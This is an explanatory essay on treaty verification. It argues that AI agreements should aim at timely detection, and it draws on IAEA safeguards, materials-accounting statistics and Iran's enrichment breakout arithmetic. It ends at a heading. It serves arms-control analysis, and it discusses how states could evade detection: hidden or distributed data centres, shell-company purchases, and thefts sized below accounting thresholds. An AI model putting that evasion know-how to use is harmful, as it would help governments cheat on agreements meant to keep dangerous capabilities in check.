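# Catching cheaters in time: timely detection as the goal of AI treaty verification

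## Two goals for verification: preventing cheating or catching it in time

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how they develop artificial intelligence (AI), and verification means checking whether they comply. Verification can aim to prevent violations by making them physically or technically impossible, however much risk the violator is willing to take. Or it can aim for timely detection, which means discovering a violation early enough for others to stop the violator from benefiting. Timely detection leaves cheating possible, but the hope is that a government will not cheat if it expects others to find out and act before it has gained anything. Nuclear inspectors have worked toward timely detection for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

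### What an AI treaty might limit

The most common proposal is a limit on large training runs. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, in which thousands of specialised chips process data and adjust the model's internal numbers. Researchers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations performed. The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). A treaty could forbid runs above some threshold, or allow them only under licence. It could also cap the number of chips a country holds, limit the size, number and location of the data centres that house them, or restrict certain kinds of research. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),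 combines several of these measures. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research, and would track chips to check compliance with the FLOP thresholds. The treaty would let people go on using today's safe applications.

Computing power is the usual thing to monitor because chips are physical objects that come from a small number of factories and that inspectors can count, whereas ideas and software cross borders unseen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following chips through their supply chain and relying less on searches for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and a violator may not need a single conspicuous one, because developers are getting better at distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one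 model. Scher and Thiergart think that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that FLOP is a rough proxy for danger. They would prefer limits based on a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe, but they think the science of AI safety is too immature to support one. They also expect that a treaty may one day have to cover what developers do with a model after the main training run.

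### What verification involves

Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The party that checks is the verifier, and the party being checked is the prover. In a treaty between two rivals, each side would play both roles.

Wasil and colleagues list ten methods and sort them by how much cooperation they need. A country can use satellite images, customs records, financial intelligence, estimates of electricity use and tips from insiders without anyone's permission. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers require the host country's consent. Chips that automatically report their location or use require rules about how manufacturers build them.

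Suppose the prover reports a data centre with 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month. The prover keeps a register of what the chips did, and the verifier tests it, for instance by re-running a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the tested entries account for 7.1 million chip-hours, the verifier only has to consider whether a forbidden run could fit into the remaining 100,000. This works only for sites the prover has declared. An undeclared site has no register to test, so the verifier also needs to know where all the chips went.

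Rivals need verification because neither will hold back on the other's word. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

### Where things stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no AI treaty with verification exists, and the agreements between the United States and China fall well short of one. Their dialogue on AI came out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026, though at first only Beijing announced it as a formal outcome (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). In September, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold the next round in November and to open a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Neither step comes with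 enforcement or verification, and Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in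 Miami in mid-December. Researchers have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November and written by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, proposes turning broad safety goals into concrete claims that another country could check. It presents oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ways of checking as complementary, though it describes some of the mechanisms as much less mature than others, and it calls for the two countries to develop the tools through research that both can trust.

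### Prevention and deterrence by detection

A jeweller could prevent the theft of a tray of diamonds overnight by locking it in a vault that no tool could open. Jewellers tend instead to buy a decent safe and an alarm, and rely on the police. If a burglar with good tools needs thirty minutes to open the safe, the alarm goes off after two, and the police are ten minutes away, they will arrive before he can open it. A burglar who knows these numbers will probably stay at home.

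An AI treaty offers the same choice. For prevention, manufacturers could attach to every AI chip a secure processor that controls which other chips it can exchange data with, so that nobody could connect enough of them for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart describe such a design, with an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. For detection, the chips could stay as they are, and inspectors would count them, install cameras and return to recount them. A government could still move the chips to a secret site, but the other governments would find out.

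Prevention needs tamper-proof hardware, which nobody can interfere with, not even a state laboratory that has a large budget and physical possession of the chips. Detection can rely on tamper-evident hardware, which shows whether someone has interfered with it, as long as somebody checks it soon enough. This standard is easier to meet, which matters for what governments could do now. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that physical inspections could start immediately if countries granted access, while most of the other mechanisms in their survey needed years of research first. They thought one version of the secure processor might take less than two years to design and test, after which technicians could fit it to existing chips.

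Detection is a lower bar than prevention, but it works only on a government that fears punishment, and only if others will respond when they detect cheating. Perfect prevention would work even on a government that doesn't fear punishment.

In practice the two goals overlap, because a preventive measure that a determined government can eventually defeat still delays it. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips, for example 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. Such a group can answer users' questions efficiently but is nearly useless for a large shared training run. A government with physical control of the building could presumably rewire it, but rewiring thousands of groups would take time, and inspectors might notice.

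### The timing condition

Whether detection is timely depends on three durations. Breakout time runs from a government's decision to break the rules until it has the prohibited capability. Detection time runs from the start of the violation until the other parties discover it. Response time runs from discovery until a measure denies the violator the benefit of the violation. Response time therefore includes the weeks governments spend arguing over the evidence and what to do about it, and it doesn't end with a protest or sanction that leaves the project running.

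The timing condition is that detection and response together must take less time than breakout:

*detection time + response time < breakout time*

For the jeweller, 2 + 10 < 30, with eighteen minutes to spare. For a treaty, suppose (the numbers are invented) that a forbidden project takes twelve months, and that the other parties would need five months to notice it and four more to stop it. Nine is less than twelve, so the condition holds. If better training methods shorten the project to eight months, the condition fails, even though the inspectors are as good as before. The verifier's deadline, the latest moment at which discovery is still useful, is breakout time minus response time. In this example it falls from eight months to four.

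Breakout time starts with the decision to break out, but detection time starts only with the first forbidden act. If a government spends two months on planning that breaks no rule, those months count toward breakout time even though the verifier has nothing to find. A careful analyst therefore subtracts them from breakout time before comparing it with detection time.

The durations are also uncertain, and a violation may go undetected. Wasil and colleagues allow for this when they write that verification should ideally give "early" and "reliable" warning signs. "Early" means that the parties could detect non-compliance relatively quickly, "before a nation achieved any meaningful unauthorized advantage in advanced AI development". "Reliable" means that detection would be very likely. A method can have one quality without the other. A yearly audit that never misses anything is reliable, but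 a 90-day training run could start and finish between two audits. Satellite images might reveal a suspicious building within days of the start of construction but still miss most such buildings.

This definition leaves out the response, which the timing condition includes. It also doesn't specify how large an advantage must be to count as meaningful, or what probability counts as "very likely". Wasil and colleagues trace the idea to a 1946 report on the control of atomic energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has since turned it into numerical standards. Whether AI allows anything similar is disputed, since its gains might come too fast, or be too decisive, for any response to matter.

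### Covert and overt violations

A covert violation is cheating that a party hides from the others. Scher and Thiergart expect most attempts to get around a ban on large training runs to be covert, perhaps with the work spread thinly over many sites. According to Wasil and colleagues, a government could put a data centre underground and release its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power plant, where heavy electricity use looks normal. It could also buy through shell companies or use older chips that attract less attention. Most of these measures slow the project down, so secrecy lengthens breakout time, which helps the verifier, but it also lengthens detection time.

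In an overt violation, a government cheats openly, for example by announcing that it is leaving the treaty, sending the inspectors home and starting training. Detection time falls to almost nothing, so the condition becomes response time < breakout time. But breakout time also falls, because the government no longer has to hide and can use every chip it owns at full speed. How far it falls depends largely on what the treaty limited. If the treaty banned only large runs and left countries with big stocks of chips for lawful work, the chips are already installed, and breakout may take little longer than the training run itself. A cap on chip holdings would force the government to make or buy more chips first.

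A government can also cheat in secret first and then withdraw openly. In the twelve-month example, if a response takes four months, the government could work in secret for a little over eight months before withdrawing. The others would then know what it was doing, but they would have less than four months left, too little time to respond.

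## How nuclear safeguards define timely detection

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in March 1970. States that join it without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. They must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the nuclear material in their power stations, fuel factories and laboratories stays in peaceful use. These checks are called safeguards. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, later approved a model safeguards agreement known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

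Paragraph 28 gives safeguards two aims. The first is the "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons, to other explosive devices "or for purposes unknown". The second is to deter such diversion "by the risk of early detection". Diversion means removing material from its declared use. Because the definition includes unknown purposes, inspectors do not have to prove that a government is building a bomb, only that material is missing and nobody can account for it.

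### Why the agency aims at detection

The agency has little choice, because it cannot stop a government from cheating. In a booklet on the aims and limits of safeguards, the IAEA (1983) wrote that a state can send armed police to recover stolen plutonium, while the agency has "no means of physically preventing" a state from breaking its agreement. If the Board finds a violation, it can cut off assistance, ask for the return of material the agency supplied, suspend the state's membership rights and report the matter to the UN Security Council, but any stronger action is up to other governments.

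In 1946 the United States proposed a plan that came closer to prevention. An international body would own and run the most dangerous nuclear plants, so no government would have one to misuse. The plan failed, and the remaining option was to inspect plants owned by governments or their companies. A large international study of nuclear fuel technology, completed in 1980, found no easy technical way to prevent states from acquiring explosive material.

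The agency hoped only that a government set on a bomb would find secret diversion too risky and choose some other route, such as leaving the NPT on three months' notice. Everyone would notice the withdrawal, and the government would face whatever penalties followed.

### From words to numbers

INFCIRC/153 does not define "timely" or "significant". The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts, proposed values for both in 1977. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Most of them are still in use nearly fifty years later.

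A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material that could be enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For uranium it depends on enrichment, the share of uranium-235, which is the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and power reactors typically use uranium with about 4 percent. The agency counts uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent or more, and a significant quantity is then 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Below 20 percent it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because the material would need more enrichment first.

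Conversion time is how long a government would need to turn a given form of material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency assumes the government has already built and tested everything else it needs, including the secret workshops and the non-nuclear parts. The estimate leaves out transport and final assembly. Conversion time is therefore the last part of breakout time for a government that has prepared well.

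The agency used the conversion time to set a timeliness goal, its target for how soon inspectors should discover a diversion. The goal only had to be of the same order of magnitude as the conversion time, which the agency took to mean between one and three times as long. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and the timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition.

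| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unused fuel or chemical compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

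Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they check random samples, and the agency had to decide what error rates to accept. It aimed for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with less than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. By 2001 its planners chose between a "high" detection probability of 90 percent and a "low" one of 20 percent. These figures cover only material accounting. The agency acknowledged in 1983 that it had no satisfactory way to calculate how much cameras and seals add to the chance of detection, and therefore no overall probability for a plant that uses them alongside accounting.

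### An example: spent fuel in a pond

Power reactors run on bundles of fuel rods called assemblies. After use, the assemblies contain plutonium and are intensely radioactive, so operators keep them under water in a pond. Two spent assemblies from a common type of reactor hold roughly one significant quantity. To make a bomb from them, a government would have to take them out of the pond, dissolve them, separate the plutonium chemically (a step called reprocessing), turn it into metal and shape it. The agency estimates that this would take one to three months, and its timeliness goal is three months.

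The inspection routine follows from the goal. In the 1980s, automatic cameras photographed the pond at short intervals, and inspectors went through the film every two to three months. They also counted the assemblies and measured a sample of them, in case someone had replaced them with dummies.

Suppose a government with a secret reprocessing plant removes two assemblies the day after the inspectors leave. The inspectors may not discover the loss until day 90, and by then the metal parts could have been ready for up to two months. Even if the plant works slowly, the parts are ready on the day of discovery. Detection time alone can therefore use up all the breakout time in the timing condition, leaving none for a response.

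Any margin comes from the assumption that the government has prepared everything in advance. Cochran cites a study by the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which found that a small, crude reprocessing plant could start work four to six months after construction began and yield its first 10 kilograms of plutonium metal about a week later. A government that removed the fuel before building the plant would give the others at least five weeks between discovery on day 90 and the first plutonium. A more careful government would build the plant first, and the margin would then depend on whether anyone noticed the construction.

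### Whether the goals are tight enough

Cochran, a physicist, accepts the estimate of seven to ten days for metal. He points out that in 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He finds the one-month goal puzzling, because a government that started with metal could have its parts ready about three weeks before the detection deadline.

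He also argues that even a deadline equal to the conversion time would be far too late for diplomacy. In seven to ten days, he writes, the agency's staff could not finish a report to the Board, let alone get the matter to the Security Council. This is a more serious objection than the first, because more frequent inspections would not fix it. If response time is longer than breakout time, even instant detection comes too late, and the parties can only lengthen breakout time by keeping such material out of a government's hands. (The Iran nuclear agreement took roughly this approach with enriched uranium.)

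Cochran thinks the significant quantities are too large as well. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. It estimated that a skilled bomb-maker needs only 3 kilograms of plutonium for a 20-kiloton explosion and 1 kilogram for a 1-kiloton explosion. The IAEA argued in 1983 that building bombs with less material takes highly sophisticated techniques available to the nuclear powers, which it regarded as special cases. It also said that its goals had to be achievable with reasonable effort. Lack of money also limited inspections, and in 1981 the agency carried out only about 54 percent of the routine inspection days it had agreed with NPT states.

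### Measurement error at large plants

Fuel assemblies are easy to count, but plutonium in a reprocessing plant is harder to track because it flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid, sticks to equipment and ends up in scrap. Inspectors call such places bulk-handling plants. The operator adds incoming material to the opening stock, subtracts outgoing material, and compares the result with the material present. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is almost never zero, even when nobody has taken anything.

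In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how much plutonium could disappear into this difference. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, sets out the argument for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The smallest loss that accounting can reliably detect is

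*E = 3.29 × σ × A*

where *A* is the plutonium that passes through between two full inventories and *σ* is the relative measurement error. The 3.29 comes from the two probabilities the agency chose. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, the alarm threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations above zero. To catch 95 percent of real losses, the loss must lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold.

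With one inventory a year and a measurement error of 1 percent, Miller calculated a minimum detectable loss of 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. That implies a yearly flow of about 7,500 kilograms, a standard deviation of about 75 kilograms and an alarm threshold of about 123 kilograms. If someone took 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 percent, hardly more than the 5 percent chance if nothing were taken. The agency could lower the threshold enough to detect 95 percent of such thefts, but it would then get false alarms in about 94 percent of years without a theft.

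More frequent inventories would lower *E*, because less plutonium passes through the plant between them. With weekly inventories, *E* falls to about 5 kilograms if errors in measuring what remains inside the plant are small. But a full inventory requires stopping the plant and cleaning out the equipment, which takes about a week. The IAEA accepted that an inventory every seven to ten days would mean a total loss of production, and that most operators would resist more than one or two a year.

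Two cases show how long it can take to detect or resolve a discrepancy. By 1994, the accounts of a Japanese fuel factory were short 69 kilograms of plutonium. Most or all of it was probably dust stuck inside the equipment, but measurements of the dust were uncertain by about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The operator spent $100 million and more than two years reducing the discrepancy to less than 10 kilograms. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months, even though no one was trying to hide the leak as a thief would hide a theft. The European inspectorate responsible for the plant had the same goal as the IAEA, to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within one month.

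The IAEA acknowledged the basic problem in 1983. It wrote that an error of 1 percent could exceed a significant quantity at a large plant, that it would be unreasonable to set a target nobody could meet, and that the situation was "obviously not entirely satisfactory". It relied on seals, cameras, frequent partial inventories and, at some plants, inspectors who were always present. It also noted that a smaller theft still carried some risk of detection. It adopted a looser goal for accounting, based on what instruments could achieve. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, object that this lowered the standard until existing safeguards could satisfy it. They add that cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant, with its maze of pipes, valves and tanks.

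Lyman would accept more false alarms for a better chance of detection, as people do at airports. But Kuperman and colleagues, including Lyman, warn that operators who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them or switch the system off. The critics seem to have the stronger case on the largest plants. The agency's reply does not show that it could detect the loss of 8 kilograms at a plant like Rokkasho within a month. In 2005, while the plant was still in testing, Lyman wrote that he had found no claim in any report that it could.

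### Enrichment plants

The worry at an enrichment plant is how quickly it could make weapons-grade uranium. The plant spins uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, connected in groups called cascades, and operators can make weapons-grade uranium with the same machines by changing the piping. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculated that a commercial plant big enough to fuel about 30 large reactors could produce 80 significant quantities in nine days, on idealised assumptions and starting from a month's output of reactor-grade uranium.

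The three Princeton researchers then assumed that operators in a hurry would link the existing cascades together without changing them, which wastes much of the uranium. The same stock would then yield 13 significant quantities in three days. Re-piping the plant and letting the flows settle would add time, perhaps only days. The table's conversion time for low-enriched uranium is 3 to 12 months, but a government with a plant like this might need only a few weeks, including the time to make metal parts.

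Inspectors visit enrichment plants much more often than the one-year goal implies, and under a scheme from the 1980s they can demand entry to the centrifuge halls on two hours' notice. Goldston and colleagues suggest adding instruments that watch the plant between visits, such as enrichment monitors on the pipes, detectors for the gas that escapes when someone cuts into them, and cameras whose software reports changes without releasing images. Each could send a tiny message about every six hours indicating whether a person needs to look. False alarms would have to be extremely rare. Operators could defeat the flow monitors by announcing that part of the plant was closed for maintenance, so the researchers want separate ways to detect re-piping.

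If inspectors found misuse or could not get in, the agency's Director General could call the Board together within hours. In principle, the agency could cut detection time to about a day, and most of the remaining delay would come from governments.

### From single plants to whole states

All these calculations concern declared plants. The agency had failed to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which came to light in the early 1990s. It responded by looking at each state as a whole. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement from 1997, states give inspectors more information, access to more buildings at short notice, and permission to take environmental samples outside declared sites.

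If such a state shows no sign of secret nuclear work, the agency may relax its timeliness goals at declared plants. Stolen spent fuel is of little use without a reprocessing plant, and a state with no secret plant would have to build one, so its breakout time is longer than the table implies. Kuperman and colleagues reply that this requires great confidence that the agency can find every secret plant and that nobody could ship the material to a second country. Lyman notes that the agency's own head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not ensure the discovery of all undeclared activities.

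By 2013 the agency had individual plans for 53 states, according to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). To make such a plan, analysts list every technically plausible way the state could obtain weapons material and decide which steps inspectors most need to catch. They do not judge whether the government wants a bomb. The report affirmed that timely detection and deterrence "remain fundamental", but the 2022 glossary redefined detection time, which in 2001 had meant the longest acceptable delay before discovery. It now means an estimate of the time available to detect a step on one of these routes, so the deadline can vary with each state's capabilities.

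### Two American standards

The US Congress set its own standard in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. It applies when another country wants to reprocess nuclear fuel that came from the United States and may need American consent to do so. Brookings' *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (2022) describes how Jonathan Bingham, one of the act's main sponsors, was concerned about the "inadequacy of present procedures" for controlling such approvals. Under the resulting provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Subsequent arrangements*, officials may approve reprocessing at a new plant only if they judge that it will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of a diversion "well in advance" of when the country could turn the material into a bomb.

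"Well in advance" leaves time for a response, so it is stricter than the IAEA's goals, which allow discovery at about the time the bomb parts are ready, or even later. But the act specifies no number of days or kilograms, and "foremost consideration" leaves officials free to weigh other factors. When the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed agreements with Sweden, it found the executive branch's reading of the timely warning standard legally permissible. But it concluded that an agreement with Japan failed the standard because it gave advance approval for decades of reprocessing, including at plants that did not yet exist. That agreement still took effect in 1988.

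That same year, while the Senate was considering a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, the veteran American arms negotiator Paul Nitze gave the best-known definition of "effective verification." He said that if the other side broke the treaty in any militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect the violation in time to respond effectively and so deny the other side the benefit.

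Nitze's standard also allows verifiers to miss small violations, because a few hidden missiles change little when each side has thousands of warheads. The IAEA similarly said in 1983 that the loss of one significant quantity could have serious political consequences in a state without nuclear weapons, but would hardly matter militarily in a state that already had them. How much cheating verifiers can safely miss therefore depends on how much difference a small gain would make.

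### Who decides what is adequate

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Each extra visit was also an opportunity for espionage. The negotiators never closed the gap, and other disagreements remained too. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

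Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. On this account, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions, because instruments have known detection limits and evasion takes resources, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Some also exploit real uncertainty for political ends. For example, a state could muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and called any remaining possibility of cheating unacceptable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a state caught cheating. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for acceptable risk followed from the science alone.

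The IAEA's numbers are partly political too. The agency said in 1983 that they could not be deduced from physical or technical axioms and had to depend partly on policy. Its members still disagreed in 1989, when *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett) found a wide range of views on what timeliness meant, how much of it safeguards needed, and whether to put effort into faster detection or into detecting smaller losses.

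Daley expects the same dispute over a limit on AI training. Governments would have to agree on how large an undeclared training run verifiers must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. Some objections will expose real defects in a treaty, while others will come from opponents who present every conceivable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the treaty.

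## What the Iran agreement and past nuclear cases show

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six other governments and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme. The American negotiators chose limits meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This agreement is probably the closest any has come to applying the timing condition with real numbers. Older cases test the theory differently. Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran all broke nuclear rules in secret, and it is now fairly clear who found out and how late.

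### How to calculate breakout time

For Iran, breakout time meant the time needed to produce one significant quantity of uranium enriched to about 90 percent, roughly 28 kilograms of metal. It did not include the time needed to build a bomb. Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a country has, how much uranium it has already enriched, and to what level.

Enriching uranium means removing atoms that are not uranium-235. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of which are uranium-235. To reach 3.67 percent uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 810 of the others. Removing about 155 more brings the uranium to 20 percent, removing another 23 brings it to 60 percent, and removing about 4 more brings it to 90 percent.

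Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

*work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)*, where *V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))*

*P*, *T* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and *p*, *t* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The table shows the formula's results for one significant quantity, assuming the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 if the plant starts from natural uranium and 0.7 percent otherwise. The last column is for a plant that does 5,000 units of work a year.

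| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 6,100 kg | 5,400 units | 13 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 840 kg | 1,460 units | 3.5 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 130 kg | 430 units | 1 month |
| Enriched to 60% | 42 kg | 110 units | 8 days |

These figures assume ideal conditions, and a real plant would lose some time rearranging pipes and filling machines. But they show why a stock of highly enriched uranium matters so much, since about 98 percent of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60 percent.

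### How the 2015 agreement bought a year

Before the agreement, Iran was running about 10,000 centrifuges, mostly its oldest model, the IR-1, and had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. An IR-1 does about 0.9 units of enrichment work a year. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about two months to turn low-enriched uranium into material for a bomb. The Obama administration estimated two to three months.

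The agreement allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran could enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas. That gas contains about 200 kilograms of uranium, a quarter of what one bomb requires, so Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. Making enough for one bomb this way would have taken about 4,400 separative work units. The permitted centrifuges could do about 4,550 a year, so they would have needed nearly a year.

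No single limit would have been enough on its own. With the stock limited to 300 kilograms of gas but 10,000 centrifuges, breakout would have taken about six months. With 5,060 centrifuges but the old, larger stock, it would have taken less than four months. If the 300 kilograms had been enriched to 20 percent, breakout would have taken five weeks.

The one-year breakout time gave the other parties a generous margin. If inspectors had taken a month to notice a breakout at a declared plant, governments would still have had eleven months to debate a response, impose sanctions or use force.

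### From a year to days, and then to nobody knows

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran began dropping its commitments step by step a year later and had stopped implementing all of them by 23 February 2021. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that breakout time had shrunk from about twelve months to about twelve days.

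Iran did most of this in the open, and inspectors detected and reported it as it happened, but nobody found a response that reversed the build-up.

When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges at three declared plants and, by the IAEA's estimate, 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That is enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. Even if every centrifuge had been a first-generation IR-1, Iran could in theory have produced the uranium for the first bomb in about two days.

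The United States joined the attack on 22 June. MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) describes an early American intelligence assessment that put the delay to the programme at only a few months. Fortune (2025) reported that the analysts also thought Iran had moved some of its highly enriched uranium beforehand and that its centrifuges were largely intact. The assessment now appears to have underestimated the damage to the plants, since the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three, but it may well have been right about the uranium.

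American agencies later estimated a longer delay, though they were estimating the time Iran would need to build a finished bomb. Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported in May 2026 that the estimate had been three to six months before the strikes and rose to between nine months and a year afterwards. It had not changed after two months of a new war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. The attacks in that war had mostly hit conventional military targets, and as far as anyone knew, Iran still had its uranium.

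There is no longer a reliable figure for breakout in the narrower sense. Jakes (2026), in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands*, wrote in August that a few weeks of processing could turn the 60 percent stock into material for nine or ten bombs. That requires working centrifuges, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency has no information on how many Iran has, or on the size and location of its uranium stock. By early December 2026, inspectors had not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost eighteen months, although the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks (Reuters, 2025).

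Military action against Iran may have lengthened its breakout time, but it also left inspectors almost unable to monitor the nuclear program. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the 2025 attack. Inspectors have never seen it and do not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the United States threatened more attacks.

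### What breakout time leaves out

Critics of the 2015 agreement objected that the year Iran would need to produce enough nuclear material for one bomb applied only to plants that inspectors knew about. Iran could build a secret plant instead, as it had done before.

The agreement partly addressed the risk of a secret plant by letting inspectors track the uranium and centrifuges it would need from the beginning of the supply chain. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists measures including continuous monitoring of centrifuge production, stored centrifuges, and uranium mines and mills. Iran also needed approval through a UN channel for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. To supply a secret plant, it would have had to hide a second supply chain as well. But most of these measures had an expiry date, and all of them depended on Iran's cooperation.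 In June 2022 Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment, and the agency says it can never fully reconstruct what Iran produced after that.

A stock of highly enriched uranium makes the objection more serious, because Iran would have a smaller plant to hide. To make material for one bomb within a month, using newer centrifuges that each do about five units of enrichment work a year, Iran would need around 13,000 centrifuges if it started from natural uranium but fewer than 300 if it started from 60 percent. Those 300 could fit in a fairly small building. Outsiders are already watching one underground site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

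The second criticism is that Iran would still have to turn 28 kilograms of uranium gas or metal into a working weapon before it could threaten a city. Just before the 2025 strikes, Iran was perhaps days from having the material but three to six months from a bomb, so the usual breakout figure, which counts only the time to get the material, made the danger look closer than it was.

The negotiators still had a good reason to count only the material. Enrichment needs large plants and uranium that inspectors can measure, while weapon designers can work in ordinary-looking laboratories. Once the uranium has left a known plant, outsiders may not find it again. Building the weapon does take extra months, but a verifier may not be able to see that work, and its length is hard to estimate. Slattery and colleagues quote the former inspector David Albright, who thinks Israel's killing of Iranian scientists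 has made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that works.

### Who caught the cheats, and how late

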